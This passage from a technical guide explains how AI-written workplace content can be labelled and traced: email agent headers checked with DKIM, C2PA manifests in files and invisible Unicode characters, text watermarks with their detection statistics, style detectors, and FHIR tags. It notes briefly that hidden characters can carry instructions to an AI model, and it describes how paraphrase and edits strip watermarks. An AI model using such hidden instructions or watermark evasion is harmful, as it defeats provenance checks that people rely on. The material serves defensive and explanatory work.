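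In the same months, Slack (2026) also moved its automatic system notices from Slackbot to a separate sender called "Slack", so routine notices no longer share a name with an AI assistant.

### Email fields that name the people responsible

An agent with its own mailbox can send email from its own address, which is already a useful mark. But the shop that lost orders would also want to know which person to contact if the message was wrong. Email has long had a `Sender` field for cases where one person writes a message and another, such as a secretary, sends it. Levine (2025) took part in a discussion of whether this field could also cover agents, on a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. The field can hold an agent's address, but it does not show that the address belongs to software.

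Chuang and Gustafsson (2026), both at Google, propose two new fields for this purpose in *Agent Attribution Header Fields*. Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF, and they intend it as an experiment, not a standard. Version 00, dated 19 June, expires on 21 December 2026, and no version 01 appears to have followed. The details may change, so developers should check the IETF's datatracker site for a newer version before they write any code.

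The first field, `Agent-of`, contains the email addresses of the people responsible for the agent. Its presence also means that an agent sent the message. A team can list several addresses or one shared address. If the agent starts a second agent, it should pass the addresses on, so that the second agent's emails can also be traced to a person.

The second field, `Agent-attribution`, is only for software. It holds structured data in JSON format, encoded as a string of letters and digits, and can describe more complicated arrangements, such as one person owning the agent and another giving it the task. Chuang and Gustafsson have not yet defined names for these roles, so two companies adopting the field today would probably choose different names and not understand each other's data.

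Both fields concern who sent a message, not who composed it. They can apply to an email that Mara writes herself and the agent only sends, but not to one that the agent drafts and Mara sends from her own mail program. Unlike the AI-Disclosure header that Abaris proposes for web pages, neither field indicates how much the AI contributed.

### How receivers check the fields with DKIM

Anyone can type a name into an email header. The draft therefore tells receivers to use the new fields only after checking them with DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the signature that a sending domain puts on its mail. It works in four steps:

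1. The company publishes a public key in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of domain names, and keeps the matching secret key on its mail server.
2. For each email, the server computes a short fingerprint of the body. It then signs that fingerprint together with a chosen list of header fields and puts the result in a field called `DKIM-Signature`.
3. The receiving server reads the domain from the signature and fetches the public key.
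4. It computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature. If the body or a signed field has changed in any way that matters, the check fails.

With the new fields, the header of the email to the shop could look like this, with the two long values at the end shortened:

```
From: Incident Agent <incident-agent@example.com>
To: orders@shop.example
Subject: Checkout outage this afternoon
Date: Thu, 12 Nov 2026 16:20:00 +0000
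Message-ID: <outage-47@example.com>
Agent-of: Mara <mara@example.com>
Agent-attribution: eyJhcHByb3ZlciI6Im1hcmFAZXhhbXBsZS5jb20ifQ==
DKIM-Signature: v=1; a=rsa-sha256; c=relaxed/relaxed;
  d=example.com; s=key1;
  h=from:to:subject:date:message-id:agent-of:agent-attribution;
  bh=BMIF...; b=Sw58...
```

The string after `Agent-attribution` decodes to `{"approver":"mara@example.com"}`, and "approver" is an invented name. In the signature, `d` is the signing domain, `s` selects the key and `h` lists the signed fields. The last two entries in `h` are easy to forget. If a mail server signed only its usual fields, the signature would still be valid, but it would not cover `Agent-of`, so receivers would have to ignore that field.

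Receivers must also check that the domain of each responsible person's address matches the signing domain, so that a stranger cannot send mail that names Mara as responsible. Subdomains are acceptable, so a signature from `mail.example.com` would match Mara's address. Legitimate mail also fails the check if a company sends it through an outside service that signs only with the service's own domain. The company then has to set up signing under its own domain.

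A successful check shows that the company's mail system signed the claim that Mara is responsible. It does not prove that she knew about the email, and Chuang and Gustafsson stress that the field does not indicate whether the sender is trustworthy. The shop's staff may not see the field, since mail programs hide most header fields and the draft does not require them to show this one. For now, the email should also include a plain sentence such as "Our AI agent wrote this message, and Mara checked it", if that is true. DKIM protects that sentence too, because the signature covers the body.

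### What forwarding does to the fields

The effect of forwarding depends on the method. If the shop's server automatically forwards the email to another mailbox without changing it, both fields and the signature normally stay intact. The receiving server can check them as before, because the public key still comes from the original sender's domain.

Mailing lists often change messages, for example by adding a footer or a subject-line tag. *Identifying Email Forwarding* (Chuang, 2024) describes how this can break the original signature. The `Agent-of` line may still be in the header, but receivers must no longer rely on it. A new signature from the mailing list does not help, because the list's domain does not match Mara's address.

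An older system called ARC was meant to preserve the results of such checks in transit, but *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) proposes retiring it. The IETF is working on a successor to DKIM, called DKIM2. Under the agent draft, receivers should prefer DKIM2 results where they are available.

When a person at the shop clicks "Forward", the mail program creates a new email with its own header. `Agent-of` and `Agent-attribution` do not carry over, and the new signature comes from the shop's domain. The recipient sees an ordinary email from a colleague with the agent's text quoted below. A sentence in the body naming the agent and Mara would still be there unless the colleague deleted it.

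## Content Credentials for documents and plain text

A sentence such as "Our AI agent wrote this message" survives forwarding, but anyone can type it or delete it. Content Credentials offer stronger evidence because they put a signed record inside the file. They suit finished files such as photos and PDFs, but plain text is harder to mark because it has no separate place for a record.

### The parts of a manifest

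The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) calls this record a manifest. In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) defines three parts:

- Assertions are statements about the file, for example how it came into being or what an editor changed. One of them contains a hash of the content, a fingerprint like the one DKIM uses for the body of an email.
- The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each.
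- The claim signature is a digital signature over the claim.

When the incident agent saves its report as a PDF, the software behind it can write the assertions, build and sign the claim, and embed the result in the file. According to C2PA's implementation guidance, every standard manifest needs an assertion that records whether the software created the content or opened something that already existed. For the agent's report, the entry could look like this:

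```json
{
  "label": "c2pa.actions.v2",
  "data": {
    "actions": [{
      "action": "c2pa.created",
      "digitalSourceType":
        "http://cv.iptc.org/newscodes/digitalsourcetype/trainedAlgorithmicMedia",
      "softwareAgent": { "name": "incident-agent" }
    }]
  }
}
```

The `digitalSourceType` line marks the content as AI-generated, using the IPTC term introduced earlier. Developers write the entry in this readable form, and the manifest stores it in a compact binary format.

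If the agent had edited a report that Mara wrote, the action would be `c2pa.opened`, and the manifest would list her version as an "ingredient" with the relationship `parentOf`. Another relationship, `inputTo`, covers input to a generative model, such as a prompt. The agent could list the server logs this way, so Jonas would know where to check the stated cause.

A company may not want customers to see its prompts or log names. C2PA's guidance suggests keeping a detailed manifest for internal use and publishing a copy without the sensitive assertions. The claim in the public copy has to record that assertions were removed.

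### Why one changed word breaks the hash

C2PA recommends a hash function called SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 256-bit value. A tiny change to the data produces a completely different value. The hash of "hello" begins with `2cf24dba`, and the hash of "Hello" begins with `185f8db3`.

Suppose the agent's report contains the line "Probable cause: no free database connections", and someone deletes the word "Probable". A validator, the software that checks manifests, computes the hash of the shortened text, which no longer matches the one in the assertion. The editor could put the new hash into the assertion, but then the assertion would no longer match its hash in the claim. Correcting the claim as well would break the signature, and only the holder of the signer's secret key can sign the corrected claim with that key. The editor could still delete the manifest or replace it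 with one signed with a different key.

An embedded manifest cannot contain a hash of the whole file, because writing the hash into the manifest would change the file. The software therefore skips the manifest's own bytes. An example in the specification does it with this entry:

```json
"exclusions": [{ "start": 9960, "length": 4213 }]
```

The validator leaves out 4,213 bytes starting at position 9,960 and hashes everything else. Listing the parts to hash instead proved unsafe because attackers could add content outside those parts without changing the hash.

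A failed check shows only that the content changed after signing, whether the edit corrected a typo or added an invented cause. An editing program that supports C2PA can avoid the failure by adding a new signed manifest that refers to the earlier version, but most programs that tidy or reformat text will change it without doing this, so the hash will no longer match.

### How a validator decides whether to trust the signer

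C2PA's specification sets out the validator's work in roughly this order:

1. Find the active manifest, which is the last one in the file.
2. Check the claim, its signature and its time-stamp.
3. Check whether the issuer has revoked the signer's certificate, the document that ties a public key to a name.
4. Check the assertions and any ingredients.
5. Compute the hash of the content and compare it with the one in the manifest.

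A manifest can pass all the mathematical checks and still come from an impostor, because anyone can create a key and a certificate with any company's name on it. The validator must therefore also check who issued the certificate. C2PA maintains a trust list of authorities that issue certificates to makers of software and hardware, and a validator trusts a signer whose certificate leads back to one of them. A company can also configure its own validators to accept certificates that it issues to its agents, but validators outside the company would still treat those signers as unknown.

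Someone may open a report after its signing certificate has expired. A time-stamp from a trusted service solves this by showing that the signer used the certificate while it was valid.

Content Credentials are easy to implement incorrectly. In March 2026, *feat: Content Provenance experiment* (erik-sv, 2026) proposed adding them to the AI plugin for WordPress, the website software. A reviewer using an AI tool reported that the code checked only whether the hash of the text appeared somewhere in the manifest. It ignored the signature, so anyone could have written a manifest containing the right hash and received a "verified" result. A later version added a signature check.

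The same proposal shows that a trusted signature may name a less useful party than readers expect. If WordPress signed for all its users, the signature would mean "published via WordPress" rather than "published by example.com". To be named itself, a publisher would need a certificate from an authority on the trust list, and one of the plugin's maintainers thought most sites would not get one. A site could also sign with a key it generates itself, but that key is not on the trust list, so the badge would be yellow instead of green. The same choice arises with office tools. A signature from the vendor of Mara's AI assistant would show which product made the file, but not which company vouches for it.

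*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper based on a longer technical study, advises against using C2PA yet for high-stakes purposes such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. An incident report can become legal evidence if the shop sues over its lost orders, so the company should keep its own logs even if it signs the report.

### Three ways to attach a manifest to text

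Version 2.4 of the specification has three methods for text, and Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers all of them. Encypher sells signing services, so it has a commercial interest in the format's adoption. It also knows the format well, since its chief executive, who posts as erik-sv, co-chairs C2PA's task force on text and says he wrote its text specification.

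For a web page, the manifest goes in the `<head>` of the HTML, the part that browsers do not display. A developer can embed it in a `<script>` element or, preferably, link to a copy stored elsewhere:

```html
<link rel="c2pa-manifest"
  href="https://wiki.example.com/manifests/outage-47.c2pa">
```

A page may have only one such manifest. This method works well for a page that a company exports once and doesn't change. It is awkward for a live wiki, which may insert the reader's name or a list of recent changes each time someone opens the page. The wiki would have to sign every version it sends, or keep the signed text separate from the changing parts.

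For source code, configuration files and other structured text, the manifest goes in a comment, between two fixed delimiters. writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, another software library, gives forms for most common comment styles. In a Python file, the line would be:

```text
# -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- https://wiki.example.com/manifests/outage-47.c2pa -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----
```

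Markdown files, which many wikis and documentation systems use, can hold the same block in their front matter, a short section of settings at the top. The block can contain a link, as here, or the manifest itself, which *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.0* encodes as letters, digits and a few symbols. A link is shorter, but it stops working if the company moves its wiki without moving the manifests.

Plain text has no comments or hidden header, so the third method puts the manifest in invisible characters at the end of the text. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a library for this method, the specification allows it only where no other method is feasible. Such cases include chat messages and paragraphs that people will copy from one program to another.

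Developers need to check the version number when they read older instructions, because the appendix numbering changed. Appendix A.7 covers the invisible method in version 2.3 but the HTML method in version 2.4, which moved the invisible method to A.8.

### One byte in the invisible encoding

The invisible characters are variation selectors, part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The Unicode Consortium defines them as characters that select a particular form of the character before them. One of them turns a plain heart symbol into a colored emoji. There are 256 of them, enough to represent every possible value of a byte.

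Byte values from 0 to 15 use the selectors U+FE00 to U+FE0F, and values from 16 to 255 use U+E0100 to U+E01EF. The wrapper around an invisible manifest starts with a fixed code, `C2PATXT` followed by a zero byte, so that software can recognize it. The first byte, the letter C, has the value 67 and becomes a selector as follows:

1. Because 67 is above 15, it belongs to the second range.
2. Subtracting 16 gives 51, which is 33 in hexadecimal.
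3. Adding hexadecimal 33 to E0100 gives E0133, so the character is U+E0133.
4. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, that character takes up four bytes: `F3 A0 84 B3`.

Software reads the manifest by reversing the calculation. The Unicode Consortium numbers the selectors from 1 to 256 across both ranges, so a selector's number is one more than the byte it represents. For example, U+E0133 is selector 68, so it represents byte 67.

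One byte of the manifest therefore becomes four bytes of text, or three if its value is below 16. The 4,213-byte manifest in the specification's example would add up to 16,852 bytes. Now take a two-line outage summary:

```text
Checkout failed for 47 minutes.
Probable cause: no free database connections.
```

The message is 77 bytes long. Adding the manifest and the wrapper's short header would increase it to nearly 17,000 bytes, about 220 times its original size, although it would look the same on screen. The table compares the methods for this manifest.

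| Method | Approximate addition |
|---|---|
| Link in HTML | 80 bytes |
| Link in a comment | 110 bytes |
| Manifest embedded in HTML or a comment | 5,700 bytes |
| Manifest in invisible characters | up to 17,000 bytes |

C2PA also allows compressed manifests and suggests them for small files with large manifests. Signatures and keys barely compress because they look like random data, which limits the savings.

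### What survives copying

Copying the whole outage summary also copies the manifest, provided that neither program drops the characters. Copying only the first line omits the manifest, which is at the end. Copying only the second line may include the manifest, but the hash no longer matches. Pasting two signed messages into one document produces two manifests, which Encypher's library reports as an error.

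With the invisible method, the software removes the manifest and converts the text to a standard Unicode form before hashing. Unicode can store a letter such as "é" as a single character or as an "e" plus an accent, and programs sometimes convert one form to the other. This conversion does not change the hash, but other automatic changes, such as replacing straight quotation marks with curly ones, do. The comment method hashes the file's exact bytes, so even converting Windows line breaks to Unix ones changes the hash.

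### Invisible characters and AI costs

The WordPress proposal used the invisible method and at first saved the characters as part of each post. In April 2026, a reviewer testing the plugin's other AI features found that requests had jumped from about 800 input tokens to about 90,000. The features were sending the manifest to the AI model along with the text.

This is a serious drawback for workplace tools, where agents routinely read text that other agents wrote. AI companies usually charge by the token, so the reviewer's request would have cost over a hundred times more for the same visible text. A manifest that long also takes up room the model could use for other documents.

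The developer moved the signed text into a separate field and left the normal post clean. WordPress would insert the signed version when someone viewed the page, with automatic paragraph formatting switched off to keep the hash valid. This fixed the problem for other plugins, but an outside agent reading the published page could still take in the invisible characters. In May 2026, the proposal was still waiting for approval and had no fixed release date.

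### The dispute over Unicode's rules

On 13 January 2026, Constable and Hadley told the committee responsible for Unicode that C2PA's scheme uses valid characters in a way the standard does not permit (*Embedded Metadata in "Plain" Text*, 2026). The Unicode Consortium's *Chapter 23* describes variation selectors as a way to specify standardized variants of characters. A selector is supposed to follow a character for which the standard defines a variant. C2PA instead strings thousands of them together to store unrelated data. Constable and Hadley considered the chapter's rules binding but acknowledged that its discussion of variation selectors doesn't explicitly mention conformance.

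The committee had already considered another proposal for marking AI text, which would have added two new control characters. The committee's experts objected that such characters can disrupt searching and text shaping, the process that joins and positions letters in scripts such as Arabic. Constable and Hadley conceded that this objection would not have adequately answered C2PA, because C2PA's manifest goes at the end of the text, where it is unlikely to affect either process.

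They suspected that Article 50 had made the matter urgent, because regulators might expect metadata even in plain text files. They also reported that Microsoft, at least, would argue for exempting plain text from the rules. The final Code of Practice does not ask for metadata in free-form text, so a company that follows it does not need invisible manifests.

The committee discussed the scheme on 21 January. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) list concerns about fragility, security and conformance, and note that text with embedded metadata is really structured data. The committee also found its own standard's wording on conformance and plain text deficient. It recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and assigned one member to clarify which uses of variation selectors break the rules.

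C2PA kept the invisible method in version 2.4. The objection matters in practice even if nobody enforces it, because developers who follow Unicode's rules have no reason to preserve long runs of selectors, and deleting them may follow the standard more closely than keeping them.

### When security filters delete the characters

Security filters have a stronger reason to remove invisible characters, because attackers can use them to give an AI model instructions that a person cannot see. A filter that deletes all variation selectors leaves the outage summary readable but removes its manifest, making it indistinguishable from text that nobody signed.

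A partial filter can have the same effect. Some emoji need selectors from the first range, so a filter might keep those and delete the second range. All seven letters of `C2PATXT` fall in the second range, so the filter would remove the code that identifies the wrapper, and a validator would probably report no manifest. If a program cuts off the end of a long message, the code remains but the manifest is incomplete. Encypher's library has an error for manifests shorter than their stated length, so it can detect this damage.

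If a file loses its manifest, C2PA allows a company to recover the manifest from a searchable repository of copies, using a watermark or a fingerprint of the content. The guidance recommends that a person check any match found by fingerprint, because similar files can have similar fingerprints. For example, two routine outage summaries might differ by only a few words.

Within an organization, the safest arrangement is for the system that receives a message to validate the manifest, store the result in an ordinary field, and then delete the invisible characters before passing the text to an agent. This keeps hidden instructions and thousands of useless tokens away from the agent. The system should also keep the original message, because auditors cannot verify a signature from the field alone.

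### PDF and Office files

Documents avoid most of these problems because their formats have room for extra data. C2PA's specification covers PDF and formats based on ZIP, which packs several files into one. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP packages that store text, styles and pictures as separate parts, so the manifest can be another part that readers never see.

Editing remains a problem because saving a Word document can change its bytes, even if the visible text stays the same, and the old hash then no longer matches. C2PA advises creating manifests only at significant points, such as when someone first creates or exports a file, partly because signing takes time and may require online services. For the outage report, the company could leave the shared draft unsigned and sign the PDF it sends to the shop. Before relying on this method, it should send a test file through its email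 system and document storage and validate the copy that arrives.

Microsoft 365 also has settings for AI watermarks. As Microsoft described them in May 2026, they cover images, audio and video, so turning them on won't label the text of a Word document. Microsoft's newer marks for text don't help Jonas either, because only software can read them.

### An origin field in the document library

A simpler option is to record the origin in the library where the company stores its documents. SharePoint and similar systems let administrators add columns to a library, just as they might add one for a project name. Following the earlier suggestion to record actions instead of a degree of AI involvement, the entry for the outage report could contain:

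```json
{
  "AIActions": "drafted",
  "Agent": "incident-agent",
  "RequestedBy": "mara@example.com",
  "HumanActions": "skimmed",
  "FactsCheckedBy": "",
  "VersionChecked": ""
}
```

The field names are made up, and the company can change them to suit its work. Jonas would see the columns beside the file name and could filter the list for AI drafts whose facts nobody has checked. A downstream agent could request the same fields with the document, which would add perhaps a hundred tokens.

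The connector the agent uses to save files should fill in the first three fields, which makes them platform-set marks. People would fill in the rest. If `VersionChecked` is 3 and the document is now at version 5, readers can see that the check no longer covers the whole text.

The fields are unsigned, and in most libraries anyone who can edit a document's properties can change them. The version history usually shows who did so, which is enough to trace ordinary mistakes but not to protect against a dishonest administrator. The fields may also be lost when someone downloads the file or converts it to PDF. The company can reduce that risk by having its export tool copy them into a line on the first page and into the manifest of the signed PDF.

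## Watermarks in the wording, and detectors for unmarked text

When someone copies two paragraphs from a document into an email, a watermark in the wording is copied too, unlike an origin field in the document library. However, the watermark works only in fairly long passages, and few people outside the AI companies can check for it. Style detectors work on unmarked text, but their only evidence is how the text reads.

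### How a secret key changes the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes how likely each possible token is, and the software picks one at random, choosing likelier tokens more often. After the words "Checkout was", the model might give "down" a probability of 50%, "unavailable" 30% and "offline" 20%. All three fit, so the software can favor one without harming the sentence.

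*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design that is easy to follow. Before generating each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to choose which tokens in the vocabulary are "green", then makes those somewhat more likely. The green tokens change with the previous token, so no word becomes suspiciously common. For example, "offline" may be green after "was" but not after "went". Anyone with the key can work out which tokens in a finished text are green and count them, without needing the model or the prompt.

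Text from other sources also contains green tokens by chance. The detector therefore computes how far the count exceeds the expected number:

```text
z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))
```

T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of a random fluctuation.

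Suppose γ is 0.5 and 70% of the tokens are green. A 200-token text then has 140 green tokens instead of the expected 100. By chance, the count typically varies by about 7, so z is about 5.7, a score that unmarked text would reach roughly once in 100 million texts. A 20-token chat reply with the same share has 14 green tokens instead of 10, and its z is only 1.8.

For texts this short, the formula also overstates the evidence. It implies that about 1 in 27 human replies would have at least 14 green tokens, but an exact count of the possible outcomes gives 1 in 17. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), a statistical study of seven text watermarks, uses the exact method for the green-list design. If colleagues typed 5,000 replies of this length a day and the company flagged every one with at least 14 green tokens, it would wrongly flag almost 300 a day.

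With γ at 0.5 and 70% of tokens green, z equals 0.4√T, so doubling the score takes four times as much text. The 2023 paper reported detection from as few as 25 tokens, but a 25-token text reaches a z of 5 only if every token is green. Most chat replies and ticket fields are too short for a useful result, which is consistent with the EU Code not requiring watermarks below 200 tokens.

### The tournament in SynthID-Text

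Google uses a different design, SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. It leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes how the software picks from them:

1. The software draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities. After "Checkout was", they might be "down", "unavailable", "down" and "offline".
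2. It uses the key and, typically, the previous four tokens to give each word a score of 0 or 1.
3. The candidates meet in pairs, and the higher score wins. If "down" scores 0 and the other two words score 1, "unavailable" and "offline" advance.
4. The words get new scores for the next round, and the last candidate left becomes the next token.

A detector with the key recomputes the scores and checks whether the words in the text score higher than expected by chance. The watermark is strongest where the model has several plausible words to choose from. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* points out that a token with a probability of 94% fills nearly every place in the tournament, so it wins whatever its score.

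Google tested the design on about 20 million live Gemini responses. According to *Watermarking* (2026), users' feedback showed no statistically significant drop in quality.

### Which text has a watermark, and who can check

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that Google has marked text in its consumer Gemini products since 2024. It was unclear for longer whether text that developers request through the Gemini API was also marked. In the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the first person to answer said that it was not, but later corrected this to say that it was. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's method as a version of SynthID-Text. OpenAI uses its own design, textGrain, which it announced on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

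| Company | Text with a watermark | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini apps and, according to the forum thread, API text | No public or self-service tool for text from Google's hosted models |
| Anthropic | Text from supported models worldwide, including through the API | Regulators, media, researchers and similar groups, plus selected companies checking their own Claude output |
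| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; API text only if the customer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organizations |

Google has released an open-source SynthID-Text detector, but it works only for organizations that run a model with their own keys. The public SynthID Detector on Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page accepts images, video and audio. OpenAI's public verification tool likewise covers images and audio but not text. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who proposed an early text watermark in 2022, told Byrne that he was "disappointed" by the lack of effective tools for the public (*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, 2026).

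An incident agent built on OpenAI's API writes unmarked text unless its developer turns the watermark on. Anthropic warns that the watermark on six older Claude models may be unreliable if the developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. Developers often lower the temperature to make an agent's output more consistent, but this also leaves fewer word choices that can carry the watermark.

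If Mara's employer built the agent on Claude and has a provider's duties under EU law, it might qualify to check the agent's output. It could not use that access to identify text from Gemini or ChatGPT, because each company has its own key.

### What editing does to the signal

In OpenAI's tests, its detector found the text watermark more often in longer passages. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports detection rates of about 80% for 200-token passages on psychology and 95% for 400-token ones, with the detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked text by mistake. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

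The drop is so steep because one edit can damage the evidence from several tokens. In the green-list design, changing a token also changes the sorting for the next one. If someone replaces a quarter of the tokens at random in the 200-token example, only about 56% of tokens are unchanged and follow an unchanged token, and the expected z falls from 5.7 to about 3.2. If the sorting depended on the previous four tokens, only 24% would be unchanged along with all four before them, and z would be about 1.3. Edits confined to one paragraph do much less harm, because the rest of the text keeps its signal.

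The results in *ByteMark* (2026) seem more encouraging. The green-list design and SynthID both kept an AUC above 0.95 after 15% of the words were randomly deleted, or after random tokens amounting to 15% of the text were inserted. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. But a company has to pick a fixed threshold, and according to the paper, a high AUC does not guarantee many detections at a threshold set on unedited text. OpenAI's 17% is therefore closer to what a company would experience.

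Paraphrasing damages a watermark more than scattered edits do. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), the detector found SynthID in 59 texts but missed it in 58 of them after a paraphrase. Google's system may do better, because the test used an open-source configuration that, before any paraphrasing, detected only 20% of its own watermarked texts and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked ones. The paper also cites a 2025 test in which SynthID detection fell to about 50% after paraphrasing and 23% after translation. If another AI system translates the text, its own watermark may replace the original one.

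Newer designs recover part of the loss. *TTMark* (2026) uses pairs of tokens, and its detector searches edited text for places that still line up with the key. In a laboratory test with 30% of each passage edited and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raised SynthID-Text's detection rate by 13.3 percentage points after rephrasing and 12.3 points after translation into another language and back.

### Templates leave few words to choose

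Many workplace records follow a template, such as "Service: checkout. Duration: 47 minutes. Status: resolved." A correct entry allows almost no freedom in wording, known technically as entropy, so there are almost no word choices that could carry a watermark.

Suppose the agent fills in a 200-token incident form and can freely choose only 40 of the tokens. If 70% of those 40 and half of the other 160 are green, the form has 108 green tokens and z is about 1.1. A 200-token form can therefore be harder to detect than a free-form message a tenth as long.

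*EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues) compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks at three levels of entropy and found that they had difficulty performing consistently across the levels. OpenAI similarly found that detection was substantially lower for mathematics than for psychology. Anthropic expects a weaker signal in factual passages, and in code, where the exact wording often matters.

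Templates can also cause false alarms. The z-score assumes that green tokens occur independently, but every report on the same template shares the same fixed words. If those words include an unusually high share of green tokens, they will raise the z-score of every human-written report on that template. A company should exclude fixed headings and standard sentences before testing a document.

### What a detected watermark leaves out

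A detected watermark usually means that a particular company's model probably chose some of the words. Anthropic's watermark contains nothing about the user, the organization or the conversation, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. The email that Mara read carefully and the ticket she never opened would give the same result, as would text that an employee of another company generated with the same model.

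A provider could use a separate key for each customer, but then a detector would have to try them all. With 1,000 keys and a 1% false-positive rate for each, an ordinary human text would match about ten of them. Avoiding these false matches requires a much stricter threshold and therefore longer texts. A signed record avoids this problem because it can name the people and the agent involved.

The watermark also has no fixed boundaries within a document. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a design from Meta, therefore searches longer text for marked regions. That could show which paragraphs of a wiki page came from the agent, but not whether anyone checked them.

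A missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. The text may come from a model that doesn't add watermarks, or later edits may have removed the watermark. A match is more informative, but someone can forge a watermark, so even a strong match needs supporting evidence.

### Judging unmarked text by its style

Style detectors such as Pangram are programs trained to recognize differences between human and AI writing, for example frequent use of the word "quietly", which Anthropic mentions as typical of AI models. They need no key, so they can examine text from models without watermarks and text written before watermarking began.

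Detectors' error rates vary so much with the kind of text that no single current figure applies to workplace writing. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays on average, and that 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI writing. Several early detectors looked for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language often use simpler, more predictable phrases.

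Those detectors are old, and later results are better. Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from a graduate admissions test and reported near-perfect separation of AI-generated and human-written essays, with no sign of bias against non-native writers. Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, acknowledges a 2025 study that found Pangram highly accurate on the study's test texts. These results don't establish how well a detector will work on an engineer's hurried incident notes.

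An organization can measure a detector's false-positive rate by running it on 1,000 of its own documents from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nearly all of which were written by people. If the detector flags none, its false-positive rate for similar documents is probably below 0.3%. The sample should include documents by staff who write in a second language, and the test needs repeating when the detector changes.

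### Why style cannot establish how a text came about

Schnell's argument begins with overlap. If a person and a model could both have written a text, its words alone cannot reveal the source with certainty. When both sources are equally common, the smallest average error that any detector can achieve is:

```text
smallest error = ½ × (1 − TV)
```

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much human and AI writing differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. At 0.9, even the best possible detector would be wrong 5% of the time. "The service is back up" is clearly in the overlap, since either a person or an AI could have written it. A longer text may contain more evidence, and the formula allows very good detection where the two kinds of writing differ. But TV has no single value, because an engineer's notes and a lawyer's letter differ from AI text in different ways.

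The meaning of a positive result also depends on how common AI text is, both for watermark detectors and for detectors of unmarked text. Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human ones. If 100 of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags 95 of them but also 495 human essays, so only 16% of the flagged essays are AI-generated. If half of the essays are AI-generated, the figure is 95%. A company's wiki pages from early 2023 may resemble the first case and last month's tickets the second, so a flag on one of those wiki pages may deserve less trust than a flag on a ticket.

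Even a detector that always judged the wording correctly could not show how the text was developed. Las Vergnas imagines two researchers who end up with the same text. One let a model build the argument and accepted it without question, while the other developed it through long, critical discussion and then asked the model to write it down. No detector could tell the two apart, because the words would be identical.

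Las Vergnas also found that Pangram classified unchanged sentences differently when other parts of the text changed. The trials were few and do not give an error rate, but they are a reason not to treat a label on one sentence as a fact about that sentence. Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference sections from the text the tool is meant to judge.

The strongest reply is that uncertain evidence can still be useful, which both Schnell and Las Vergnas accept. A high score on a long report can justify a closer look, but it cannot show that Mara used an agent or broke a rule. Each of those claims needs separate evidence, such as a log, a draft or a conversation with her.

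### Choosing a method for the task

Watermarks are useful for long, free-form text that has lost other records of its origin, such as a supplier's 20-page report, if the organization can access the right detector. Providers can also use them to check that their own products mark their output, and Germani and Spitale accept that they are useful for tracing large volumes of automated text. For chat replies, ticket fields and filled-in forms, a company should rely on the sending account and the platform's log.

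Style detectors are better suited to whole collections than to single documents. Suppose a detector finds 95% of AI pages, wrongly flags 5% of human ones and flags 30% of the pages in a wiki. The estimated share of AI pages is then (30 − 5) / (95 − 5), or about 28%, provided the error rates hold for that wiki. A company could use this estimate to decide whether its old pages need a review, and the individual scores to decide which pages to read first. It should not enter a score in a page's origin field as if it were a record of the origin, or discipline an employee because of a score.

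## Marking entries in structured records

Most fields in a ticket or a patient record hold too few words for a watermark, but the database that stores them can record where each value came from. Health care has the most developed scheme for this. Many hospital systems exchange data in a format called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which divides a patient's record into units called resources, such as a lab result or a care plan. *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide from HL7, the organization that maintains FHIR, describes how to mark resources that an AI produced or changed.

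The guide relies on the system that writes the data to report whether an AI was involved. It does not cover detection, so any AI involvement the system doesn't report goes unmarked.

### One code for a record or a field

The guide has two levels. At the first, a short code, `AIAST` ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), shows that an AI was involved. At the second, a separate resource called Provenance can name the model, its inputs, the prompt and any person who verified the result. HL7 shows the code on a whole record with this observation, here without its clinical content:

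```json
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "id": "glasgow",
  "meta": {
    "security": [{
      "code": "AIAST",
      "display": "Artificial Intelligence asserted",
      "system": "http://terminology.hl7.org/CodeSystem/v3-ObservationValue"
    }]
  }
}
```

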